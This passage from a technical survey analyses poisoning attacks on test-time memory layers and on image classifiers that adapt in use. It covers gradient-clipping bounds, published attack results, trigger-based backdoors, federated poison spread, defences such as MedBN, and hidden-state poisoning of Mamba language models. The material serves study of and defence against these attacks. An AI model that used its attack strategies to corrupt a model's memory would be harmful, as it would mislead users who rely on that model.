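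With constant gates, clipping also limits what an attacker can add to the memory over any number of tokens. Let βc be the most that one clipped gradient can add to the update S. Each later step keeps a fraction η of it, so the attacker's part of S can't exceed

βc(1 + η + η² + …) = βc/(1 − η)

The memory adds S at every step and keeps a fraction 1 − α of what it already has. Summing in the same way gives the bound on the attacker's total contribution:

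βc/(α(1 − η))

The attacker's own gradients cannot change any single read at a unit query by more than this limit. The limit is tighter for a short passage, since n tokens can contribute at most nβc/(1 − η).

The general bound is loose. With β = 0.5, c = 1, α = 0.01 and η = 0.9, it is 500, or 50 without momentum, in a memory whose stored values might have length 1. An attacker is unlikely to get near either number in a memory that writes one token at a time, because the residual vanishes once the memory returns the attacker's value. The attacker would have to supply new keys or very large values to keep writing at full strength.

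Clipping gives every token the same maximum contribution, so an attacker who writes one token in twenty, spread evenly through the text, can contribute at most a twentieth of the combined maximum. Without clipping, one enormous residual could outweigh all the rest. Other tokens mostly stay below their maximum, though, while an attacker would try to reach it every time, so the attacker's share of the actual change could exceed a twentieth.

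The derivation also assumes constant gates, but in Titans the gates depend on the text. If an attacker's passage keeps α at 0.001 and η at 0.99, the ceiling rises from 500 to 50,000. A designer could restore the ceiling by forcing α above some minimum and η below some maximum. But a minimum α would make the memory keep losing legitimate content even when nothing in the text warrants forgetting.

The bound also covers only what the attacker adds, not what they erase through the forget gate. Clipping also limits corrections. Suppose an attack has left an error of 5 at some key, and benign text then repeats the correct value eight times with β = 0.5. Without a clip, the error falls to 0.02. With a clip at 1, each repetition removes only 0.5, so the error is still 1.

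### Clipping tested against poisoning

In the closest direct test, which used ordinary training, Hong, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2020) trained classifiers on data that contained an attacker's examples (*On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping*). The gradients of poisoned examples tended to be larger than those of clean ones and to point in a different direction. The difference grew when they retrained a model that had already learned the clean data. Such a model resembles a test-time memory that predicts familiar text well. As a defence, they used a training method from privacy research that clips each example's gradient and adds random noise.

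Gradient clipping worked well against an attacker who knew the model's weights and used a single poisoned example to try to make it misclassify one chosen input. In a linear model of shopping records, clipping at 0.1 cut the attack's success rate from 46.6% to 9.3%. On small colour photographs, the same clipping cut it from 50% to 21%, but the model lost 48% of its accuracy. Adding noise gave about the same protection on the photographs, and the model lost 15% of its accuracy.

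When the attacker could use several poisoned examples, clipping hardly helped. On the shopping records, the attack succeeded at least 94.7% of the time at every clip setting. A tighter clip only raised the average number of examples the attacker needed, from 1.08 to 5.43. Clipping turned one write into four in the collision example by the same mechanism. Heavy noise stopped these attacks, but the linear model lost about three-quarters of its accuracy.

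Clipping did not weaken one attack, which aimed to lower a model's accuracy in general. The relative loss of accuracy was 17.8% without clipping and 21.7% with gradients clipped at 2. Hong and colleagues found that 3,970 of the attack's 4,320 poisoned examples were copies of a single image. They call the attack unrealistic because anyone who looked at the data would notice. But no one normally looks at the data that enters a test-time memory, and repeating a sentence takes an attacker almost no effort.

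These experiments differ from a test-time memory in ways that could matter. The classifiers saw the poisoned examples on every pass, for up to 50 passes, whereas a memory reads a passage once. Their training also used no forgetting or input-dependent gates. The contrast between one poisoned example and several is the result most likely to carry over, because it follows from how clipped gradients add up.

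### Rare facts are surprising too

Clipping weakens surprising writes whether they are true or false. Suppose a contract changes its delivery date in a single sentence near the end, and the new date produces a residual of 5. With β = 0.5, an ordinary write moves the read by 2.5. With a clip at 1, the write moves it by only 0.5, so the memory keeps nine-tenths of its error and will probably go on returning the old date. Clipping hinders a false date much less if a hostile page states it ten times, because the limit applies to each write separately.

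Clipping therefore shifts the advantage from the most surprising text to the most repetitive text. This helps if attackers can insert only a sentence or two, but it may do harm when a document states important information only once. Titans weights writes by surprise to capture such information. Raising the clipping threshold c protects rare facts but proportionally loosens the bound on an attacker's influence.

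### Updates that discard the gradient's size

Some newer memories go further than clipping and remove the gradient's size from the write. ATLAS and LaCT use Muon, an optimiser that *orthogonalises* each update. Any matrix is a sum of patterns at right angles to each other, each with its own strength. Muon keeps the patterns and makes their strengths roughly equal. *Test-Time Training Done Right* (2025), which introduced LaCT, says that Muon first divides the gradient by its Frobenius norm and then applies a short series of matrix multiplications. According to *Universal Test-Time Training*, large-chunk language models currently use Muon with momentum and a rescaling of the memory's rows. Models of the same family that generate new views of a scene omit Muon and momentum.

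For a single token, the gradient of a matrix memory has rank one, so its orthogonalised version always has norm 1. A residual of 20 and a residual of 0.02 therefore cause writes of the same size. Choosing a value to be as surprising as possible, the simplest way to force a write, doesn't make the write larger. Repeating a key-value pair within a chunk doesn't either, because sixteen copies of one pair still produce a rank-one gradient.

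Making every write the same size reduces the influence of strong inputs but increases that of weak ones. With a step of 0.1, a token whose residual was 0.02 ends with −0.08, so the write makes the error of a nearly perfect prediction four times as large. A residual of 20 shrinks only to 19.9. In a chunk with many tokens, a faint pattern can receive nearly the same weight as a dominant one, although a short series of multiplications raises the very faintest patterns only part of the way. An attacker would no longer need surprising text, because text with many distinct patterns would make up a larger share of each write. This makes flooding more attractive than forcing.

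Orthogonalising can also stop the write gate from weakening a whole chunk's update. LaCT multiplies each token's loss by its gate before adding up the gradients. If Muon then acts on that sum alone, shrinking every gate in the chunk by a factor of a thousand leaves the update unchanged, because Muon first divides the sum by its norm. The gates still set how much each token counts relative to others in its chunk. Larson's small DeltaNet variant kept its facts through long filler, possibly by closing its gate, but that method wouldn't work for a memory like this. Momentum would reduce the effect, since the sum would then include gradients from earlier chunks.

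Unlike LaCT, ATLAS updates its memory on a sliding window of recent tokens. A hostile token is only one of the tokens that determine each update, but it contributes to several updates before it leaves the window.

Rescaling the rows limits how large the memory can become, so residuals can't keep growing in the way described earlier. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) notes that LaCT does this after its updates and has no separate weight decay. But if a row's length is fixed, each new write displaces some of what the row already holds. Suppose a row of length 1 receives a write of length 0.5 at right angles to its contents. Rescaling the row to length 1 reduces the old contents to 89% of their strength. After ten such writes, 33% remains, even though no forget gate opened and none of the writes touched the old keys.

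## Poisoning experiments on image classifiers that adapt in use

The calculations so far describe what hostile input could do to a memory's weights, but they don't show that inputs alone can damage a trained network. The first direct evidence that they can came from experiments on image classifiers that keep learning in use. These experiments, published between 2020 and 2023, made the classifiers worse by sending them unlabelled images.

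This kind of learning is called *test-time adaptation* (TTA). A classifier trained on clear photographs does badly in fog, but even unlabeled foggy images contain information it can use to adapt. TTA methods differ in which parts of the model they update and in what they use instead of labels.

### How the classifiers update

*Test-Time Training with Self-Supervision for Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2019) describes an image classifier that adapts in use by predicting rotations. The method shares its name with the TTT layers described earlier, but it adapts a whole classifier. The network has shared layers that extract features, followed by one branch that names the object and another that predicts whether the program has rotated the image by 0, 90, 180 or 270 degrees. The rotation task needs no human labels. Ordinary training teaches both tasks together.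 In use, the model takes gradient steps on the rotation loss, which change the shared layers, before it names the object. The standard version discards the change after each image. The online version takes one step per image and keeps the result, which usually improves accuracy further on corrupted images but also lets one image affect the next.

Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020), in *Tent*, replaced rotation with the entropy of the model's own predictions, −Σ p log p, summed over the classes. Tent lowers this entropy, which makes the model more confident, because confident predictions are more often right. It changes only the scales and shifts in the network's normalisation layers, which are under 1% of the parameters. But confident predictions can still be wrong, and when a model trained on handwritten digits was tested on photographed house numbers, Tent raised its error from 71.3%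 to 79.8% without any attacker.

Classifiers can also adapt without gradients through their normalisation layers. These layers subtract a mean from each feature and divide by a standard deviation, and both numbers normally come from training. Many TTA methods, including Tent, recompute them from the current batch of test images. Each prediction then depends on the other images in the batch, which *Evaluating Prediction-Time Batch Normalization for Robustness under Covariate Shift* (2020) lists as a potential concern. Another method, DUA, updates a running average of these statistics with each new image.

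### The Lethean attack

The first of the attacks targeted the online rotation method. Perry (2020), in *Lethean Attack*, started from the condition that makes the method work. Write lₘ for the classification loss, lₛ for the rotation loss and η for the step size. A small step on the rotation loss of an image x* changes the classification loss on another image x by about

−η⟨∇lₘ(x), ∇lₛ(x*)⟩

The angle brackets stand for the dot product of the two gradients with respect to the shared weights. If it is positive, the update helps classify x. Sun and colleagues proved that, for convex, smooth losses, a suitable step on an image's rotation loss helps classify that image when its two gradients agree closely enough. An attacker therefore needs images that make the dot product negative.

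Suppose the classification gradient on a clean image is (2, 1). An ordinary image with rotation gradient (1, 1) gives a dot product of 3, so a step of 0.01 on that image lowers the classification loss by about 0.03. The same step on an image with rotation gradient (−1, −1) raises the loss by the same amount. A rotation gradient of (−10, 20) is about 16 times as long as either of these, but its dot product with (2, 1) is zero, so to a first approximation the step doesn't change the classification loss.

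Perry's attacker takes a picture from the training set and rotates it by 90, 180 or 270 degrees before sending it, without computing any gradients. The model then makes its usual four rotated copies. These are the same four pictures the original would have produced, but each now has the wrong rotation label. Perry argues that the classification gradient should still resemble that of other training images while the rotation gradient should point the opposite way, but does not report measuring this.

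Perry trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, to 90.2% test accuracy on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. In the attack, the network took one step with a learning rate of 0.001 on each rotated picture and kept the change. After every 50 pictures, Perry switched adaptation off and measured the network's accuracy on ordinary test images. A few dozen pictures heavily disrupted the network, and after about 1,000 its accuracy had fallen to around 10%, the level of guessing.

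### Surprise is not the same as harm

Perry ran the same procedure with three other kinds of input:

| Input | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|
| Turned training photographs | Fell to chance after about 1,000 |
| Random pixels with the training set's mean and variance | None |
| Photographs with heavy Gaussian noise | Some loss, slower and smaller |
| Standard adversarial images | Some loss, slower and smaller |

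The adversarial images came from the fast gradient sign method, which changes an image's pixels so that the model misclassifies that image. The method was not designed to damage the model's answers on later images, so it makes sense that these images did less harm.

The most relevant result for a surprise-weighted memory is that images of random pixels did no damage, even though they look much stranger to a person than a photograph turned on its side. One likely reason is that all four rotations of random noise look alike, so the labels give the network nothing consistent to learn, and updates from different images may largely cancel. The turned photographs all contradict something the network has learned well, and in the same way. In a memory, the equivalent would be text that produces familiar keys with wrong values. This fits the earlier calculations, in which one write at an overlapping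 key did far more damage than many writes at random keys.

Perry gives accuracies but no losses or gradient sizes, so the controls don't show how well surprise itself predicts harm. A network that guesses evenly among four rotations has a loss of ln 4, or about 1.39, and one that is confidently wrong has a higher loss. The turned photographs may therefore have been the most surprising inputs in the technical sense as well as the most harmful, even though they look ordinary.

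The code released by Sun and colleagues includes a setting that works like a crude surprise gate, skipping the update when the model is already very confident about an image. In preliminary tests, Perry found that this slowed the attack but did not stop it. Such a gate can't be expected to protect the model, because it lets through images that contradict what the model has learned.

Some later TTA methods do nearly the opposite. According to *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (2023), EATA, a successor to Tent, updates only on images whose predictions have entropy below a threshold. *Beyond Model Adaptation at Test Time* (2024) attributes this filter to the finding that adapting on high-entropy images can hurt performance. For images without labels, high entropy often means that the model has no reliable answer to learn from. A Titans memory always has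 a target value, so a large residual at least indicates what to store. A low-entropy filter gives only partial protection, because a model can be confident in a wrong prediction.

### The Distribution Invading Attack

In 2023, two groups published attacks on a wider range of TTA methods. Both described their work as the first of its kind, although Perry's had appeared three years earlier.

In *Uncovering Adversarial Risks of Test-Time Adaptation*, Wu, Jia and colleagues (2023) exploited the recomputed batch statistics. Their attacker places a few malicious images in a batch of 200 so that the model misclassifies someone else's unaltered image in the same batch.

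As a simplified example, suppose that a feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 across 190 ordinary images, and that the attacker's ten images all have the value 10. The mean of the whole batch becomes 0.5 and the standard deviation about 2.4. Normalisation then reduces an ordinary image's value of 2 to about 0.6, instead of leaving it at 2. The attacker shifts many features in many layers at once, choosing shifts that together push the target towards a particular wrong label.

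To find such images, Wu and colleagues adjust the malicious pixels over 500 gradient steps. This is a white-box attack, and the attacker also has to see every other image in the batch, which they acknowledge may be difficult in practice. They tested it on corrupted versions of CIFAR-10 and of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. These are the shares of trials in which the target received the label the attacker had chosen:

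| Test set | Malicious images out of 200 | Recomputed statistics only | Tent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 10 | 25.9% | 23.2% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 20 | 55.5% | 45.7% |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 | 40 | 92.8% | 83.9% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 5 | 80.8% | 75.7% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 10 | 99.5% | 98.7% |
| Corrupted ImageNet | 20 | 100% | 100% |

The attack also worked against four other methods, which train the model on its own predicted labels. With ten malicious images on ImageNet, it succeeded at least 92.8% of the time against every method. Against a model that only recomputed its statistics, a version aimed at all the ordinary images in a batch raised the ImageNet error from 47.8% to 79.0% with 20 malicious images. Another version attacked its target while limiting harm to the other images. On CIFAR-10, with 40 malicious images, it succeeded in more than 75% of trials and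 lowered accuracy on the rest of the batch by only about 2%.

These results provide little evidence about attacks through learned weights. In most experiments, Wu and colleagues ignored the gradient step when designing the malicious images, and including it usually changed the success rate by less than one percentage point. Larger gradient steps weakened the attack. When they raised Tent's learning rate from 0.001 to 0.005, success with five malicious images on ImageNet fell from 75.7% to 52.0%. The recomputed statistics last for only one batch, so the damage they cause does not carry over to the next.

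Wu and colleagues also attacked ETA, a method that takes gradient steps only on images it selects as reliable. With 20 malicious images on ImageNet, the attack still succeeded in 99.5% of trials, because the images ETA rejects also count towards the batch statistics.

A Titans memory doesn't normalise a token by the mean and spread of its neighbours, so the attack has no direct equivalent there. Something similar could happen in memories that rescale a whole chunk's update. As calculated earlier, if the memory clips the summed gradient, one very large residual can shrink the contribution of every benign token in the chunk. In both cases, the attacker affects other people's inputs by changing a number that all the inputs share.

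### Attacks without access to the model

*Test-Time Poisoning Attacks Against Test-Time Adaptation Models* (Cong, He and colleagues, 2023) assumed a much weaker attacker, who can't see the target's weights or even its answers. The attacker knows which TTA method the target uses and has images similar to its training data. Other users also send images to the model, and the attacker doesn't control the order of arrival. *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation* (2024) later examined what access a realistic attacker would have.

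For three of the four methods, the attacker trains a substitute model, designs poisoned images against it and sends them to the target. The substitute's training images do not overlap with the target's. DUA doesn't even require a substitute, because adding Gaussian noise to an image is enough. RPL, the fourth method, updates the same scales and shifts as Tent but uses a loss that is less sensitive to wrong labels. These are some of the results:

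| Method | Purpose of the poisoned images | Target and test images | Poisoned images | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online rotation | Raise the rotation loss at all four angles | ResNet-18, blurred CIFAR-10 | 100 | Down 36.9 points, to 27.0% |
| DUA | Distort the running statistics | ResNet-50, clean CIFAR-100 | 10 | From 76.2% to 41.8% |
| Tent | Raise the entropy | ResNet-18, foggy CIFAR-10 | 8,000, in 40 batches | Down 12.5 points |
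| RPL | Raise the entropy | ResNet-18, foggy CIFAR-10 | 8,000, in 40 batches | Down 7.7 points |

The rotation method was easier to attack than the others, which Cong and colleagues attribute to how much of the network it updates. It changes all the shared feature layers, whereas the other three change only the normalisation layers.

The paper's most striking result, the fall after ten images, involves DUA's running average rather than weights changed by gradients. Under the published settings, the first image counts for about a tenth of the new average, and later images count for less, down to a floor of 0.5%. Ten images replace about 55% of the statistics learned in training. An attacker who arrives just after the system starts therefore has up to twenty times as much influence per image as one who arrives much later.

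The Tent results are better evidence that poisoning does damage through the weights, although the effect is smaller. When Cong and colleagues tested the poisoned model, it computed new statistics from the test images, so the loss of accuracy must have come from the scales and shifts that the poisoned gradients had changed.

High entropy can, however, come with a small gradient. With two classes, the gradient of the entropy with respect to the model's logits is zero when the model gives each class 50%, and largest when it gives one of them about 82%. An attacker who made the model completely undecided would therefore cause no gradient update. Cong and colleagues probably didn't reach that point on the target, since stronger pixel changes did more damage at all the strengths they tried. In a matrix memory with unit keys and squared loss, by contrast, the gradient always grows with the loss.

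RPL lost less accuracy than Tent under attack, but it also gained less from clean images. RPL's loss function shrinks the gradient when the model is unsure. If the model gives its top class a probability of 10%, the gradient is about 16% of what ordinary cross-entropy gives. Clipping a memory's residual involves a similar trade-off between resisting attacks and learning from clean input.

Cong and colleagues also recorded losses, which Perry's paper lacks. For the rotation method, clean images had losses close to 0 and poisoned ones around 1.5. But harmless images with fog or blur also had higher losses than clean ones, and learning from them improved accuracy on other images with the same corruption. On images with a different corruption, accuracy could rise or fall. A high loss therefore showed that the model could learn from an image, but not whether doing so would improve its accuracy.

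### Recovery and the order of inputs

Clean images could repair the damage, but not always quickly. When Cong and colleagues sent DUA 500 poisoned images followed by 500 clean ones, its accuracy on blurred images ended at 66.2%, compared with 44.4% when the clean images came first. The averaging rule largely explains the difference, because even at the minimum weight of 0.5% per image, the last 500 images determine about 92% of the running average. After 20 poisoned images, 100 clean ones were enough to bring accuracy back to 64.5%.

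Adapting to unpoisoned images first gave the rotation method little protection. Adapting to 5,000 of them raised its accuracy by 8.5 points, and 100 poisoned images then lowered it by 22.6. A memory that has processed mostly unpoisoned text during a session may be just as easy to disrupt, though the 5,000 images all had the same kind of corruption and the experiment did not test stored facts.

Poisoning only some of the images did less damage. When each of 100 images had a 50% chance of being poisoned, the rotation method scored 88.5% on clean photographs, compared with 93.4% without poison. A poisoning rate of one in five lowered Tent's accuracy by 2.9 points on clean photographs and 11.6 points on low-contrast ones.

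### What carries over to a memory layer

Perry's condition applies to a memory with little change. If L is the loss on a later answer, a single write with step size θ changes it by roughly

−θ⟨∇L, ∇ℓ⟩

where both gradients are with respect to the memory's weights and ℓ is the memory's own loss. A white-box attacker could use this to rank candidate passages, and it should predict harm better than the size of the gradient does, because it includes direction. It is still an approximation for one small write.

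A trained memory may also be harder to corrupt through its own updates than the rotation method. Sun and colleagues trained on the sum of the two losses and relied on their gradients to point in similar directions in use. In Titans, the outer loop trains through the updates themselves, so it rewards writes that help later predictions. The dot product of the gradients should therefore tend to be positive on ordinary text, though not necessarily on hostile text.

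The two kinds of system also differ in what an attacker can destroy. Perry's turned photographs changed layers that held the knowledge needed to recognise every object, and in Cong and colleagues' setting all users shared those layers. A Titans-style memory that restarts with each sequence mostly holds information from that sequence, so an attack might erase that information but would leave the model's general language ability intact.

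None of the methods that update by gradient had a forget gate. Sun and colleagues set weight decay to zero during adaptation, so each hostile step stayed in the weights until later images reversed it. This let small steps accumulate throughout Perry's attack. With a constant forget gate of α = 0.01, a thousand equal steps in the same direction would add up to the equivalent of no more than 100 steps, and with α = 0.001, about 632. The effect of such a slow attack should therefore level off in a memory with a forget gate.

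The classifiers also used learning rates that did not depend on the content of each image, so hostile images could not increase the size of their own updates by opening a write gate, and a trained gate could not reduce it. Both can happen in a Titans memory, so the number of images these attacks needed is a poor guide to how many tokens an attack on a memory would take.

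## Realistic attackers and defences in test-time adaptation

In *On the Adversarial Risk of Test Time Adaptation*, Su, Li and colleagues argue that the attacks of 2023 exaggerated the danger to adaptive classifiers by giving the attacker a lot of help. A service that adapts in use changes its weights constantly and keeps them on its own servers, so an outsider normally can't read them. Customers also can't see each other's images, whereas Wu and colleagues' attacker could. Su and colleagues also object that Cong and colleagues sent all their poisoned images before anyone else's arrived, because in practice poisoned images have to compete with other people's input.

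### An attacker with a public copy of the model

Su and colleagues' *grey-box* attacker knows only the model's architecture and starting weights, which are often public. The attacker keeps a copy of the model and, after each set of poisoned images, trains it to match the class probabilities that the service returns. The poisoned images seem to arrive in their own batches, between other users' batches. If so, the damage must come from changed weights, because the attacker and other users share no batch statistics. That would make this attack a closer comparison for a test-time memory than Wu and colleagues' attack.

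The setting also favours the attacker by letting them send half of all the images and change each pixel by up to 0.3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Su and colleagues designed two kinds of poison. The high-entropy kind pushes the model towards giving the correct class zero probability and all the others equal probability. Maximising entropy alone, as Cong and colleagues did, can leave the correct class as the most probable. The low-entropy kind makes the model confident in a wrong class. It pairs each class with a different wrong one, because some adaptation methods give less weight to a label that becomes too common.

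In both cases, the attacker also keeps the image's intermediate features statistically close to those of the original. For the low-entropy kind, this constraint raised Tent's error on other users' images from 20.2%, about the same as with no attack, to 54.1%. The harmful update evidently carries over to other images only if the poisoned images have features similar to those of ordinary ones. A hostile write to a memory has a similar limit, since it changes only what the memory returns for keys that overlap with the one written.

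The table shows error rates on corrupted CIFAR-10 for Tent, RPL, EATA and four other methods. TTAC keeps the features close to their training distribution, and SAR skips uncertain images and seeks weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. CoTTA learns from a slow average of its own past weights, and ROID keeps blending its weights with the original ones. The last column gives the error rate under the more damaging of the two attacks when the attacker knows the live weights.

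| Method | No attack | Low-entropy poison | High-entropy poison | Live weights known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | 19.7% | 54.1% | 73.9% | 73.6% |
| RPL | 21.0% | 52.0% | 72.4% | not tested |
| EATA | 18.0% | 45.2% | 29.7% | 52.3% |
| TTAC | 17.4% | 34.0% | 18.7% | not tested |
| SAR | 18.9% | 26.8% | 24.6% | 27.4% |
| CoTTA | 16.5% | 18.1% | 17.5% | not tested |
| ROID | 16.4% | 19.1% | 17.0% | not tested |

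The earlier attacks did much less damage under the same restrictions. Wu and colleagues' method raised Tent's error to 26.0% and Cong and colleagues' to 33.8%, and neither pushed any other method above 23.4%. Su and colleagues conclude that these classifiers are more robust than people had believed. That is true of CoTTA and ROID, but their own attack raised the error of Tent and RPL far above the 43.8% of a model that didn't adapt.

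Their results also weaken one of their objections. Hiding the live weights made almost no difference for Tent and SAR, and weakened the attack on EATA by only seven points. But the attacker had to keep its copy of the model up to date. When the attacker made the low-entropy poison from the starting weights alone, EATA's error was only 23.3%.

A user attacking a test-time memory in an open-weight model could reproduce the memory's state by running the same text through a copy of the model, so they wouldn't need to estimate anything.

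The attacker's share of the input mattered more. When one image in ten was poisoned, Tent's error was still 39.2%, but EATA's was 22.2% and SAR's was 19.9%, not far above normal. The dataset mattered too. On corrupted ImageNet, the high-entropy attack raised Tent's error from 63.5% to 78.0%, still slightly below the 82.1% error of a model that didn't adapt.

### A trigger that leaves other predictions alone

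An operator might notice an attack that makes one label suspiciously common. Nguyen and Nguyen (2026), in *Sample-wise Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Test-time Adaptation*, designed an attack that instead changes labels only for images with a chosen trigger, such as patches in the corners or a faint wave pattern. The attacker might stick a patch on an object that someone else's camera photographs. The attacker knows the starting weights but not the adaptation method, the current weights or other users' images.

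The attacker first practises on their own images, putting the trigger on some, adding adjustable pixel changes to others and leaving the rest alone. They then tune the pixel changes so that the triggered images receive the target label and the untouched ones keep their usual predictions. These two aims conflicted in 99.9% of the tuning steps. Adding the two losses together gave a success rate of 38%, compared with 87% for the first aim alone. Nguyen and Nguyen instead keep each step close to the one that best serves the attack, which raised the success rate to 91%.

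When the attacker controlled half of each 200-image batch, the attack succeeded 79% to 96% of the time on corrupted CIFAR-10, across five adaptation methods and two triggers. On corrupted ImageNet, it succeeded 88% to 97% of the time. Label frequencies stayed close to normal. Their KL divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ) from the frequencies without an attack was 0.006, compared with more than 0.03 for an earlier attack on whole classes.

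Nguyen and Nguyen also measured changes in the entropy of predictions and how often the model gave an altered copy of an image a different label. On both measures, the full attack looked about as abnormal as the version not designed for stealth, so an operator who routinely tested altered copies might notice it.

The attack also differs from a stored backdoor because it works mainly by shifting the mean and standard deviation of the batch, so the attacker's images must be in the same batch as the triggered one. When the attacker's share of the batch varied but was usually near a tenth, the success rate fell to about 38%.

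A memory could hold a trigger in its weights if the trigger phrase produced keys at right angles to all other keys, but real keys are unlikely to be so completely separated.

### Poison that spreads through shared updates

*FedPoisonTTP* (Iftee, Hasan and colleagues, 2025) studies users who share what their models learn without sharing a batch. In *federated* adaptation, a server sends one model to many devices. Each device adapts it to its own unlabelled images and returns the change in weights, and the server adds a weighted average of these changes to the shared model. The attacker controls one device and sees only the models the server sends out.

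To choose the poison, the attacker has to predict what the other devices will contribute. Suppose a weight has risen by 0.10 per round, and the attacker estimates that their own device caused 0.02 of that. They expect the others to add 0.08 in the next round, and look for poisoned images whose effect, combined with that 0.08, would do the most harm. The attacker corrects the estimate using the next model the server sends out. The attacker also balances the classes, limits the size of the update, and keeps the features of the poisoned images close to normal, so that the damage transfers to other people's images and simple checks don't catch the attack.

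Iftee and colleagues report that the damage spread to many honest devices and persisted. If ten devices return equally weighted changes, only a tenth of the attacker's change enters the shared model in each round, but every device then starts from the altered weights. A provider that averaged users' test-time memories into a common one would let an attack spread from one user to others in the same way. Resetting each user's memory after a session would not remove what the provider had already merged.

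### Replacing the mean with the median

The mean is a weak point in batch normalisation because a single extreme value can move it any distance. *MedBN* (Park, Hwang and colleagues, 2024) replaces it with the median, which stays between the smallest and largest ordinary values as long as the attacker controls less than half the values.

The bound loosens as the attacker's share grows. If the ordinary values follow a bell curve, 40 extreme images out of 200 can shift the median by at most about a third of a standard deviation, and 80 can shift it by nearly one. The attack's success rate rises along with this calculated limit. These are the results for a targeted attack on a model that only recomputes its statistics, on corrupted CIFAR-10:

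| Malicious images out of 200 | Largest shift of the median (standard deviations) | Success with mean | Success with median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.07 | 21.6% | 7.1% |
| 20 | 0.14 | 42.0% | 10.3% |
| 40 | 0.32 | 84.0% | 19.2% |
| 60 | 0.57 | 96.7% | 26.8% |
| 80 | 0.97 | 99.5% | 38.3% |

On corrupted ImageNet, with 20 malicious images per batch, MedBN cut the attack's success rate against Tent from 91.5% to 0.4%. But without an attack, MedBN raised the error of the model that only recomputes its statistics from 66.6% to 69.6%.

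MedBN does not fully limit the influence of outliers, because it still uses a mean to compute the spread, averaging the squared distances from the median. In the earlier example, ten images with a value of 10 among 190 ordinary ones reduced an ordinary value of 2 to about 0.6 after normalisation. With MedBN, it becomes about 0.8, because the outliers barely move the centre but still inflate the spread. Park and colleagues tried using a median for the spread as well, which defended strongly but lowered accuracy substantially.

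The defence was also weaker against an attacker who poisoned every batch to cause general errors. The attack raised Tent's error on corrupted CIFAR-10 from around 15% to 35.7% with ordinary normalisation and 25.8% with MedBN. The attacker controlled a fifth of each batch, knew the live weights and saw everyone's images. Su and colleagues' more restricted attacker, with the same share of each batch, raised Tent's error to 62.2%. The comparison is rough because the networks and attack settings differ, but access to more information doesn't guarantee a more damaging attack.

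Nguyen and Nguyen's trigger attack still succeeded 72% to 84% of the time against MedBN. They explain that the median blocks the gradients an attacker would use, because changing any other value in the batch doesn't affect it. They avoid this by designing the images on the original model, which uses ordinary normalisation. But their attacker supplied half of each batch, and MedBN's guarantee holds only for less than half, so the result doesn't show that the attack would defeat MedBN if the attacker controlled only a small minority of the batch.

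A memory can't simply use the median, because the images in a batch are all used to estimate the same average, while each token may contain something different to store. Suppose each of 16 tokens in a chunk writes to a different column of the memory matrix. In each of those columns, one token contributes a change and the other 15 contribute zero, so the median is zero and the memory stores nothing.

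MedBN also leaves the gradient step unprotected. *Reliability-Guided Adaptive Ensembling for Robust Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) proposes a defence that wraps around existing methods and is meant to protect later updates as well as current predictions.

### Skipping uncertain inputs or writing surprising ones

EATA and SAR skip images with high entropy, whereas a surprise-gated memory writes most strongly where its prediction was worst.

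Su and colleagues tested the first choice by adding an entropy limit to a method like Tent. With ten classes, the limit lets an image through only if the model gives its answer a probability of at least about 98%. This cut the error caused by high-entropy poison from 73.9% to 35.9%, but the error caused by low-entropy poison fell only from 54.1% to 46.2%. Low-entropy poison therefore became the more effective attack. The results for Tent and EATA show the same pattern, since high-entropy poison did more damage to Tent, which has no filter, and low-entropy poison did more damage to EATA, which has one.

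Attackers don't have to plan for the filter. Park and colleagues found that malicious images designed to change other predictions tended to have low entropy anyway. These images made up 20% of each batch before filtering and at least 15% of what remained afterwards. Nguyen and Nguyen's poisoned images also had lower entropy than ordinary ones. Nguyen and Nguyen cite their success against EATA and SAR as further evidence that filtering fails, but this is less convincing because images that a filter rejects still affect the batch statistics.

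Other defences did better in Su and colleagues' tests. Training the filtered model to give consistent answers on altered copies of each image lowered the error rate to 24.0% for low-entropy poison and 20.1% for high-entropy poison. Adding a slow-moving average of the weights lowered it to about 20% for both, roughly the level without an attack. CoTTA combines similar measures and cut the success rate of the trigger attack to about 13%. But when Nguyen and Nguyen blurred, cropped and flipped their poisoned images, the success rate rose back to 41%.

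There is much less evidence on the second choice. The closest is Perry's preliminary test, in which the classifier skipped images it was already confident about. The attack slowed but still worked. Tent's large losses to high-entropy poison suggest that learning from uncertain inputs is risky, but Tent, unlike a memory, has no target value to learn from.

Surprise gating should offer some protection against inputs with small gradients. Park and colleagues' malicious images had small gradients and did most of their damage through the batch statistics. A matrix memory has no batch statistics, so similar inputs would write little to it, although they might still open the forget gate.

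Poisoned inputs that get past entropy filters because the model makes confident predictions on them are more worrying. The nearest equivalent in a memory is a false value for a familiar subject, which is likely to be written because it is surprising. A filter that skipped large residuals would block the false value, but it would also hinder genuine corrections, as clipping does.

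## Attack experiments on recurrent language models

Recurrent language models resemble a test-time memory more closely than image classifiers do, because a hostile passage can damage what they remember of the current session, as eviction would in a Titans-style memory. In *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models*, Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester looked for short phrases that make such models forget earlier text. Their main target was Mamba, which keeps information about earlier text in a *hidden state*, a set of numbers that every token updates. Mamba's forgetting depends on its input, as it does in Titans, but the hidden state is not a set of weights, and no surprise term controls what enters it.

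### How Mamba's input controls its forgetting

Each Mamba layer updates its state h as follows, where x is the layer's input:

hₜ = Āₜhₜ₋₁ + B̄ₜxₜ, with Āₜ = exp(ΔₜA)

Training fixes A, a diagonal matrix with negative entries, so each entry of the state shrinks by its own factor. How much it shrinks also depends on Δ, a positive number the model computes from the current token. If an entry of A is −1, the matching entry of the state keeps 99% of its old value at Δ = 0.01, 37% at Δ = 1 and less than 1% at Δ = 5. This is equivalent to a forget gate with α = 1 − e^(−Δ).

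Δ also controls the write. For the same entry, the published equations reduce to

hₜ = e^(−Δ)hₜ₋₁ + (1 − e^(−Δ))Bₜxₜ

so a token that erases strongly also writes strongly, whereas Titans has a separate gate for each. The size of the write doesn't depend on what the state already holds.

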